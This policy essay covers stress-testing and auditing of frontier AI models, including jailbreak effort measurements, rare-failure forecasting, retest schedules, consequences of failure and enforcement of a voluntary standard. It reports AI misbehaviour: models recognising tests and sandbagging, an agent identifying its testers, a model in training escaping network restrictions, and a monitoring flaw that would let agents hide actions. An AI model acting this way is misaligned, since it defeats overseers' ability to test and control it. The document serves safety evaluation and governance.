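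Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend best. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red-team lead said that one model took about five hours to break for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. In cybersecurity, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking the final version. A standard should therefore require a separate jailbreak time for each kind of misuse, measured on the version that customers get.

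Search times also depend on luck. If an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work, two equally strong safeguards would produce times that differ by a factor of 40 or more about once in every twenty comparisons. AISI has other evidence that its second model was stronger, because a publicly known method worked on the first and the second required a new one. But the figure of 40 is not precise. Several experts could search separately, and the testers could publish all their times, including those of experts who gave up.

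The nonprofit FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. For *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built 1,500 attacks on each of four models by combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200 on the search.

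Dollars are easy to compare with the budget in an adversary specification, since a gang with $100,000 to spend on the model can afford $278. But both time and money measure the effort of discovering a method, not of reusing one that has been published. AISI also warns that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The effort figures are most useful as a supplement to a pass-or-fail result for the whole attack.

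### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Testing alone can't measure very rare failures. By the rule of three, testers would need about three million clean runs to show that a failure happens less than once in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate such failures from much smaller samples.

Their method works because a model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it refuses once might succeed on the 5,000th try. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a request gets the harmful answer its elicitation probability. Testers who record only whether each request worked can't tell one refusal from another, but those who measure elicitation probabilities can see how close the most dangerous requests came to succeeding. They can then use extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the size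 of rare floods, to predict how dangerous the worst request would be in a much larger sample.

The method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of requests, such as 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each. Testers can ask each question many times, or calculate the probability that the model would write a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
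3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the requests scored at least that high. For the highest of 1,000, the share is 1 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points: ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b*.
5. To forecast the worst of *n* requests, set the share to 1/*n*, read the score off the line, and convert it back into a probability.

The line is straight if the largest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three patterns that the extremes of large samples tend towards. Then each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln *p* for the worst request by the same fraction. The example below uses invented figures and two measurements instead of ten.

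| Requests | Chance that the most dangerous request works | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The first chance is 10⁻⁶ and the second is 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third, as it does in each later row. A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see only refusals, yet the forecast is that 100,000 questions would include one that works about once in 60 tries.

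Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, this fell to 72%. The average error over that range was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

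The direction of the error matters for safety, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Because the method fits a line to only the ten highest scores, a few unusual requests in the sample can tilt the whole line. Jones and colleagues also made forecasts for at most a thousand times as many requests as in the sample, and a popular model receives far more.

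The method also assumes that attackers don't adapt, so that later requests resemble the ones in the sample. Participants in the 2025 competition saw their results immediately and improved their attacks, so their later attempts were different from their earlier ones and more dangerous. The forecast is therefore better suited to large numbers of casual misusers than to a determined gang. A forecast above the limit gives testers a good reason to look harder before release, but they still need experts to attack the model even if the forecast is below it.

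Cost also limits the method to short exchanges. Measuring 1,000 starting instructions for a network attack, with 100 runs each at $168 a run, would cost $16.8 million.

### What a clean result proves

Two groups of testers got very different results on GPT-5.6. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to the security vendor Penligent's blog, OpenAI's system card reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the specific attacks AISI reported, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version. FAR.AI also used only known techniques, while AISI's experts can invent new ones.

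FAR.AI's result is still informative. None of the 1,500 attacks succeeded, so the rule of three puts the success rate for attacks built the same way below about 0.2%, though it gives no limit for attacks built differently. FAR.AI similarly says of its own minimum standard that a model can meet it without being secure.

#### Weak elicitation

A stress test can find no problem simply because the testers didn't get the model to perform at its best. AISI spent two weeks improving the software one model used for hacking tasks, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the best version of the software, the model reached a 25% success rate while generating only about 13% as much text as it needed with an unoptimised version. A gang with the better software could therefore make almost eight times as many attempts on the same budget.

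AISI's own experts wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through Zero Energy, their hardest practice network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but the next generation succeeded the first time AISI used the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called these results "a floor, not a ceiling".

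A bad result needs checking too. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in Zero Energy's router let the models disguise their connections as internal and skip part of the attack. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The results still have value, but a developer that might lose a product launch over a failed test should have a chance to point out such errors.

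#### Models that recognise the test

A model that detects that it is being tested might refuse more often or perform below its ability (called sandbagging), and either would make it look safer. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sandbag when told to, but it had found no case of a model doing so intentionally without being told. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report (2026) reported that some models could tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

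GPT-6 Astra showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in roughly half of Apollo Research's runs. Realistic test environments may not prevent this. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite initial countermeasures.

A clean record is less informative when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model has no failures in 3,000 runs, its failure rate would normally be put below 0.1%. But if it recognised half the runs as tests and behaved better because of it, only 1,500 runs resemble real use, and the upper limit doubles to 0.2%. If it recognised 95% of them, only 150 runs count, and the upper limit is 2%. Testers can't calculate this exactly, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

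AISI has tried to detect sandbagging by reading models' outputs and by training probes, small programs that look for signs of it in a model's internal activity. The probes worked well on small models, but both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. For now, a standards body should treat a clean result from either method as weak evidence that the model was trying its best.

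#### New attacks and training to the test

A clean result can also become outdated without any change to the model. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. A model that passed in January had not been tested against it. Testers should therefore date each result and list the kinds of attack they used.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and against its latest automated attack tools. Both are sensible, but after a developer has trained a model to resist a set of attacks, a perfect score on that set mostly shows that the training worked. If a model blocks all 200 attacks from last year's test but only 170 of 200 new ones, the 15% failure rate on the new attacks is a much better guide to what a criminal could do.

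The organisers of the 2025 competition planned a private leaderboard, regularly updated with new attacks, partly for this reason. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a test was fair. AISI describes a compromise from Canada's AI safety institute, in which evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive data and details of successful attacks.

### A verdict on the ransomware test

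The ransomware test assumes a gang of five with $250,000, 60 days and up to 20 attempts to lock the records of a simulated hospital group. The following results are invented.

The testers start with the capability test, in which a gang using the model without its safeguards succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts and a similar gang without the model fails in all 20. If the model made no difference, all eight successes would fall to the first gang by chance less than 0.2% of the time. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, though, and the first gang might have had better hackers. The result is strong enough to show that the developer needs good safeguards, but the testers still have to find out whether it has them.

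Suppose one gang attacks the ordinary product and fails 20 times. That isn't enough to pass the developer, because 20 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 14% per attempt, and at that rate a gang with 20 attempts would succeed at least once in 95% of cases. The same people also made all 20 attempts, using the same ideas. The testers should therefore count whole campaigns by separate gangs and score each one as a success or a failure.

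Before the test, the standards body sets the pass mark. The testers must be 95% confident that a gang like this has less than a 25% chance of succeeding at any point in its campaign. If no gang succeeds, the number of campaigns *n* has to satisfy

(1 − 0.25)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires 11 campaigns. They would need 55 attackers and cost up to $2.75 million if every gang spent its full budget.

This pass mark is hard on good developers. If the safeguards limit each gang to a 5% chance of breaking in, the developer has only a 57% chance of getting through 11 campaigns without a break-in. The body could instead plan 18 campaigns and allow one break-in. That would give the same assurance and raise this developer's chance of passing to 77%, but it would also raise the maximum cost to $4.5 million. One break-in across 11 campaigns wouldn't prove that the safeguards are bad, so the body might call that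 result inconclusive and fail only developers that clearly exceed the limit.

In this case, all 11 gangs fail. One finds a universal jailbreak after 30 hours and gets useful help from the model, but the hospital's defenders catch the gang before it reaches the backups. The developer meets the pass mark, and the public report should include the 30 hours it took to find the jailbreak.

The 95% figure accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that real criminals have better software than the testers, that the model recognised the exercise, or that the simulated hospital was unusually well defended. The testers have to use judgement to estimate how likely these problems are. If they think there is a 15% chance that one of them seriously distorted the result, their overall confidence is roughly 0.95 × 0.85, or about 80%. This calculation treats the 95% as an ordinary probability, which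 is only approximately right, but it is more honest than publishing 95% alone.

The verdict might then read:

> This version of the model, with the safeguards in place on the test date, passes at the main level. The testers are about 80% confident that a gang with the specified resources would have less than a 25% chance of succeeding within 60 days. The verdict does not cover stolen weights, insiders, or attackers who start with a working jailbreak.

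The last exception matters because one gang found a jailbreak. If the jailbreak became public before the developer fixed it, the next gang might do about as well as the one in the capability test, which succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts. The 25% limit also applies to one gang at a time. Even if each gang's true chance were only 5%, ten independent gangs would have a 40% chance of at least one success.

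## Deciding when to repeat the test and what a failure triggers

A pass on a stress test covers one version of a model on one date, and the developer may have a more capable version within weeks. The standards body has to decide how long a pass lasts and what a developer must do after failing.

### How fast a result ages

Several estimates from 2026 suggest that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every four months. If the ability that matters in a stress test grows at the same rate, after *t* months it will be 2^(*t*/4) times as great, or 8 times after one year and 512 times after three. Both figures are extrapolations, since the estimates come mostly from software tasks and nobody knows whether the trend will last another three years.

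The table applies the same growth rate to the intervals in five existing schemes.

| Scheme | Longest normal interval | Growth in AI ability over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve bank stress tests | 1 year for the largest banks, 2 for some smaller ones | 8 to 64 times |
| Threat-led tests of financial firms under DORA | 3 years | 512 times |
| Nuclear force-on-force exercises | 3 years | 512 times |
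| Anthropic's Risk Reports, under version 3.0 of its policy | 3 to 6 months | 1.7 to 2.8 times |
| Model reports under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 6 months for a developer's most capable models | 2.8 times |

Testing every three years may be enough for a nuclear plant, whose fences and guards change slowly, but it would not be nearly often enough for a frontier model.

If an eightfold growth in ability has the same effect as cutting a task to an eighth of its length, it multiplies an attack's odds of success by about 3.2. This estimate is based on METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, where cutting a task to a twelfth of its length multiplies the odds by four. Suppose the gang in the ransomware test has a 10% chance of success against today's model, well within the 25% limit. If the safeguards stayed equally good, its chance against the developer's newest model would be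 about 17% after six months, 26% after a year and 78% after three years. This rough calculation is a reason to repeat the test every six months rather than every year.

A released model doesn't become more capable just because time passes, so most of this growth comes from its successors. The old version can still become more dangerous as attackers build better software around it. AISI built such software in two weeks for its hacking tests.

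The growth rate may also be changing. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If the doubling time fell to two months, ability would grow eightfold in six months. The body should therefore review the testing interval at least once a year.

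### Calendars, triggers and continuous testing

A fixed calendar is the easiest schedule to enforce. Developers can budget for the tests, and anyone can see when one is overdue. But a developer could release a much more capable model the week after a test and sell it for months before the next test. A developer that had changed nothing would still have to pay for a test unlikely to find anything new.

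Event triggers tie the test to changes in the model or its use. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template policy based mainly on the EU's code, uses two kinds of assessment. Light, often automated checks take place during development, including:

- each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) doubles
- after each stage of further training
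- before new teams get access to the model
- before the model gets new tools
- when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks

A full assessment takes place before release and whenever there is a material change. The developer's most capable models on the market also need one at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

A new use can be as good a reason to repeat the test as a new model. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests, designed for shorter tasks, hadn't caught. A trigger for "new tools" might not have covered this case, so the list of triggers should also include a large increase in how long a model works unsupervised.

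Measured ability can jump suddenly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that a few days of internal testing had shown significant advances in Astra's coding and hacking ability. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level, but it did not confirm the designation until 1 September. A trigger that required confirmation would have come more than three weeks late, so the rule should apply as soon as the developer can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold.

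The weakness of triggers is that the developer is usually the first to know about a change, and often the only one. The developer could also split a big update into small ones that each fall below the threshold. Ten updates that each raise ability by 10% multiply it by about 2.6. Testers should therefore measure the growth in ability since the last full test rather than since the previous version.

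Nguyen and colleagues argue that certifying a model at a single point in time fails when the system keeps changing, so they would instead certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring. OpenAI is already moving in this direction. In August, it said it was investing in automation that would use its own models to continuously attack the boundaries of its research systems. It estimated that its expanded monitoring of models' behaviour used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

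Continuous testing finds some problems quickly, but it relies on automated attacks, and nobody can run a 60-day exercise with groups of human attackers every week. The monitoring can also miss things. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A standards body that certified OpenAI's monitoring without having outsiders attack it could easily have missed this flaw.

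A combined rule would use all three approaches:

1. A developer takes the full stress test before it releases a new generation of models. It repeats the test at least every six months on its most capable models, including those it uses only internally.
2. The next full test comes sooner if measured ability has doubled since the last one, if the model gets a new kind of tool, much wider access or much longer unsupervised work, or if a serious incident reveals a weakness the test missed.
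3. Automated checks run on every version and show whether ability has doubled.
4. A pass expires if the next test is late. The developer then faces the same limits as one that failed.

If the doubling time stays at four months, the second condition would usually trigger a test before the six-month limit. That limit is mainly for cases where the triggers don't work, for instance because the automated checks underestimate the model or a developer doesn't report a change.

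A frontier developer should be able to afford two rounds a year of the 11-campaign ransomware test, which would cost up to $5.5 million. The time it takes is a bigger problem, because at the assumed growth rate, the ability of the newest models would rise by about 40% during the 60 days of the test.

METR's template lets a developer skip the six-month assessment if it will release a more capable model within a month. That avoids testing a model about to be replaced, but the replacement may never appear, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. The exemption should end on the promised date whether or not the new model is ready.

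### The ladder of consequences

In 2026, AI companies delayed releases, limited access and stopped training, mostly after incidents or worrying internal results. A standards body could arrange the same measures in steps, starting with the least disruptive.

The mildest response to a failure is to repair the model and test it again. After its long-running internal model misbehaved, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access with continued monitoring. This was fairly easy because only a small group was using the model. If millions of customers depend on a product, the company will want to keep it running during repairs.

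Restricted access lets it do that. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features at first. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. It also made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not refuse the other 8.5%, which is a good reason to limit who can try. But the restrictions also hold back defenders, and OpenAI warned that its extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

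Delaying a release protects the public from misuse while the company works on the model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release for several weeks. By 30 November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But an unreleased model can still escape, or help staff build a more capable successor. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

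#### Pausing training

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. OpenAI moved safety research to more secure systems before other work. A standard should adopt the same order, because a pause that also stops safety research could delay the repairs. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

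OpenAI's other pause followed the incident of 20 September, when a model in training got around its network restrictions. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, although OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these before it resumed training.

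OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI didn't say what improvements it would require.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to protect its weights better and improve alignment. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

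#### Withdrawal

Withdrawing a model is the most severe consequence, because customers lose something they already depend on. The clearest case from 2026 is the temporary shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, which the government forced under export controls, whereas companies chose the other measures themselves. Developers of open-weight models can't withdraw them once the weights are published, so they need to run the full test first.

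### Fixing the consequences in advance

When a company chooses its own response, it can fit that response to what went wrong. OpenAI's August pause probably suited the problem better than any rule written a year earlier would have. But outsiders can't tell whether the response is strict enough, or even whether it happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The author accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

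Competition also makes voluntary responses milder. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors, but his company, Anthropic, waits 14 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. A shared rule would reduce that pressure, at least among members, because obeying it would not put one member behind another.

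Deciding in advance what a failure triggers also makes it harder for a company to change its rules when a result is inconvenient. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework just as Astra approached the Critical level. The new rules may well be better, but a company in that position shouldn't be the only one to judge whether they are.

The main drawback of a fixed rule is that it can punish a good developer for bad luck, like the one with only a 57% chance of passing the ransomware test. Automatically banning release after a single break-in would be harsh. The body could instead require 11 more campaigns and pass the developer if none of them breaks in. This keeps the 95% assurance and raises the good developer's chance of passing to about 76%. Nearly a quarter of such developers would still fail, so the early consequences should be easy to reverse.

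Fixed penalties may also discourage honest testing. A company that knows a bad result will stop a launch has a reason to give its own testers less time or to avoid writing down what they find. Members would also fall behind during every pause if rivals outside the scheme kept going. At the assumed growth rate, a competitor would improve by about 27% during a six-week delay.

The body could settle the minimum response and leave developers free to do more. These rules are illustrative.

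| Result | Minimum response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| One break-in across 11 campaigns | 11 more campaigns against the same version | All 11 fail |
| An unreleased model fails | No release | A repaired version passes a test that includes new attacks |
| A model on sale fails | Within three days, only vetted customers keep the features involved | The same |
| A model in training escapes its environment | That run and similar ones stop immediately | Outside attackers can't get out of the repaired environment |
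| A model on sale fails and the restrictions don't contain the danger | Withdrawal | A new version passes |

The last column matters as much as the others because the companies ended their 2026 pauses, or will end them, based on their own judgment. For example, METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they found.

People may fail to carry out even a good rule. In August, OpenAI told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. If the rule covered the alert in the 20 September training run, the run was halted roughly two hours late. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) states in its headline that the kill switch failed. Unannounced drills should therefore test the operator's stop control and every consequence that must take effect quickly.

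Some cases will still need an exception. If a model fails its test while hospitals are using it to find flaws in their networks, cutting them off could do more harm than the weakness the test found. A panel with no stake in any developer could suspend a consequence for, say, 30 days, if it published its reasons and named a substitute safeguard. The developer shouldn't be able to grant itself an exception.

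## Checking and enforcing a voluntary standard

A developer has little reason to accept the consequences of a failed test unless outsiders can tell that it failed and ignoring the rule would leave it worse off than obeying. A government agency can send inspectors and impose fines, but a voluntary body has to rely on its members, their customers and their insurers for substitutes.

### Who does the checking

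The cheapest arrangement is for the company to declare that it complies. This is quick, and the company knows its own systems best, but a false or missing declaration may have no consequences. Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish test results, despite a commitment in its safety framework to share them. A draft of the framework had included capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber evaluations, but xAI left them out of the final version, published the month after the model.

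Competitors could check each other instead. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this and several other early experiments. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them. But no company wants to show a competitor its unreleased models or security weaknesses. In a group of three, reviewers also know that the company they criticise may review theirs next. A standards body could borrow engineers from its members and forbid them to pass on what they learn, as companies negotiating a merger do when they use "clean teams" to review each other's confidential information.

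Paid auditors don't compete with the companies they audit. Financial auditing shows that companies will let outsiders read very sensitive records if the terms are clear. But Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of how auditing can fail when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI also has a shortage of auditors. The specialist groups that assess frontier models probably employ only a few hundred people full time.

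Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company for long periods. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator can see how staff use a model between releases and ask an engineer why somebody skipped a check. The NRC has long kept resident inspectors at US nuclear plants, and rotates them after at most seven years so they don't get too close to the people they inspect. An evaluator from a private group has less protection than a federal inspector, because the company can end the arrangement. The contract should fix how long the evaluators stay, what they can see and what they may publish.

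### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both find "no significant problems" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, using the model through its programming interface, with its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the company hides; systems it doesn't mention | $300,000 to $600,000 |
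| AAL-2 | Months, with deeper access to models, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that differs from policy | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
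| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by a company with plenty of resources | New methods of evasion; hardware that somebody tampered with before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. Their cost estimates are rough, but even the highest is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

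The right level depends on what the company claims. The example clause on protecting weights requires two people to approve any large transfer of data. If a company skipped the second approval for 2% of its transfers, an auditor who checked 50 transfers at random would have a 64% chance of finding at least one violation, and one who checked 150 would have a 95% chance. AAL-2 is enough for this kind of check. But if staff deleted the records of the improper transfers, the auditor could read every remaining record and find nothing wrong. To catch that, the auditor needs evidence the staff can't alter, such as tamper-resistant logs from the hardware.

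Verifying that a company isn't doing something is harder still. If a developer agrees to pause training after a failed test, an auditor has to establish that it isn't training a similar model in another data centre. Brundage and colleagues would use compute accounting, in which auditors track how a company uses its computing power and look for use that the company can't explain. They expect auditors to rule out large hidden training runs only at AAL-3. A standards body that relied on audits lasting a few weeks would have to take the company's word that it had paused.

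A careful audit can also mislead if it covers the wrong system. A company might control its public chatbot well while its staff use a less restricted model internally. It might limit customer accounts strictly but leave its training servers exposed, or loosen a filter soon after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company. No auditor can examine everything, so the auditor should choose what to sample, and the public report should list anything the company refused to show.

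### Keeping auditors independent

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and would require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. They don't propose excluding all shareholders, because many frontier AI experts own shares in the developers and there might be too few auditors left. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a ban on payments that depend on the audit's result.

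Even a fixed fee can influence an auditor who hopes to be hired again. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. An AI audit firm whose only income was equal fees from six clients would get almost 17% of it from each. The frontier industry may have too few companies for the usual limit to work, unless audit firms also have plenty of other business.

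A better remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Good experimental evidence for this comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories in this group also cut their pollution.

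The Gujarat factories faced a regulator that could punish them, so the last result may not carry over to a voluntary scheme. The change in the auditors' honesty seems more likely to carry over. Without any new law, an AI standards body could collect audit fees from all its members, assign auditors from an approved list and have a second team repeat part of some audits. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, a regulator's fund and an industry levy as other possible payers, but they don't recommend one because there is little evidence about most of these arrangements.

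Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. SAFA also plans to accredit auditors, but its founders would be among the companies those auditors examine.

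An independent evaluation is of little use if the company can suppress the result. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve published safety frameworks commits the company to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A standards body could require this commitment for membership, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. Auditors may also need protection from lawsuits, since a small firm could avoid the riskiest developers if being sued over an honest but unfavourable report might bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues want this protection to apply only to auditors who follow good practice, because otherwise there might be cases where neither the auditor nor the developer is liable when something goes wrong.

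### What makes companies obey

Suppose breaking a rule saves a company $50 million and auditors catch half of such breaches. Cheating is then unprofitable only if getting caught costs more than $100 million. Expulsion from a voluntary body could cost that much or nothing, depending on what else the company loses with its membership.

#### Nuclear operators

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every operator of a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, and the team includes experienced staff from other operators. It rates the plant and keeps the rating from the public, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how uncomfortable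 this can be for an executive whose plant comes near the bottom.

Most people who study INPO consider it a success. Plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns over the next two decades and spent more of their time producing power. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from INPO.

Nuclear plant operators have strong financial reasons to care about each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every operator in the country has to contribute, and the maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor. A well-run company could therefore lose a lot of money because of another company's badly run plant. The public reaction could also hurt it, since Brundage and colleagues note that an accident like Three Mile Island can set back a whole industry,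 including the companies with better safety.

Nuclear plant operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The NRC requires plants to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident, so a company that left INPO would have trouble getting the coverage it needs to keep operating.

INPO also has the backing of a regulator, the NRC. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting the problems fixed. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe assessment of the company's management, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure had failed until the shutdown was costing the company money every day.

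If one frontier AI developer's model caused a disaster, its competitors wouldn't have to pay for the damage, and they might gain its customers. AI developers also compete for staff. When American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), most had regional monopolies, so sharing a safety lesson didn't help a rival take their business.

A standards body could create some shared liability by contract. If five members each promised $200 million towards damage that another member's insurance didn't cover, each would have a reason to insist on thorough inspections of the other four. They would also have a reason to keep reckless companies out, although those are the companies that most need inspecting. And a developer that considers itself careful would probably see little reason to sign until after a disaster.

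#### Chemical companies

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies, worried about their reputation and new laws, launched a programme called Responsible Care a few years later. Members of the main trade association had to adopt codes of good practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. At first members reported their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the programme had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

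King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this improved members' environmental performance. They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which US factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. To avoid rating a facility poorly just because it was large, they compared its releases with an estimate of what a facility of its size in its part of the industry would normally release each year.

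Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more for their size. The whole industry was cutting its releases, but after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to earn it.

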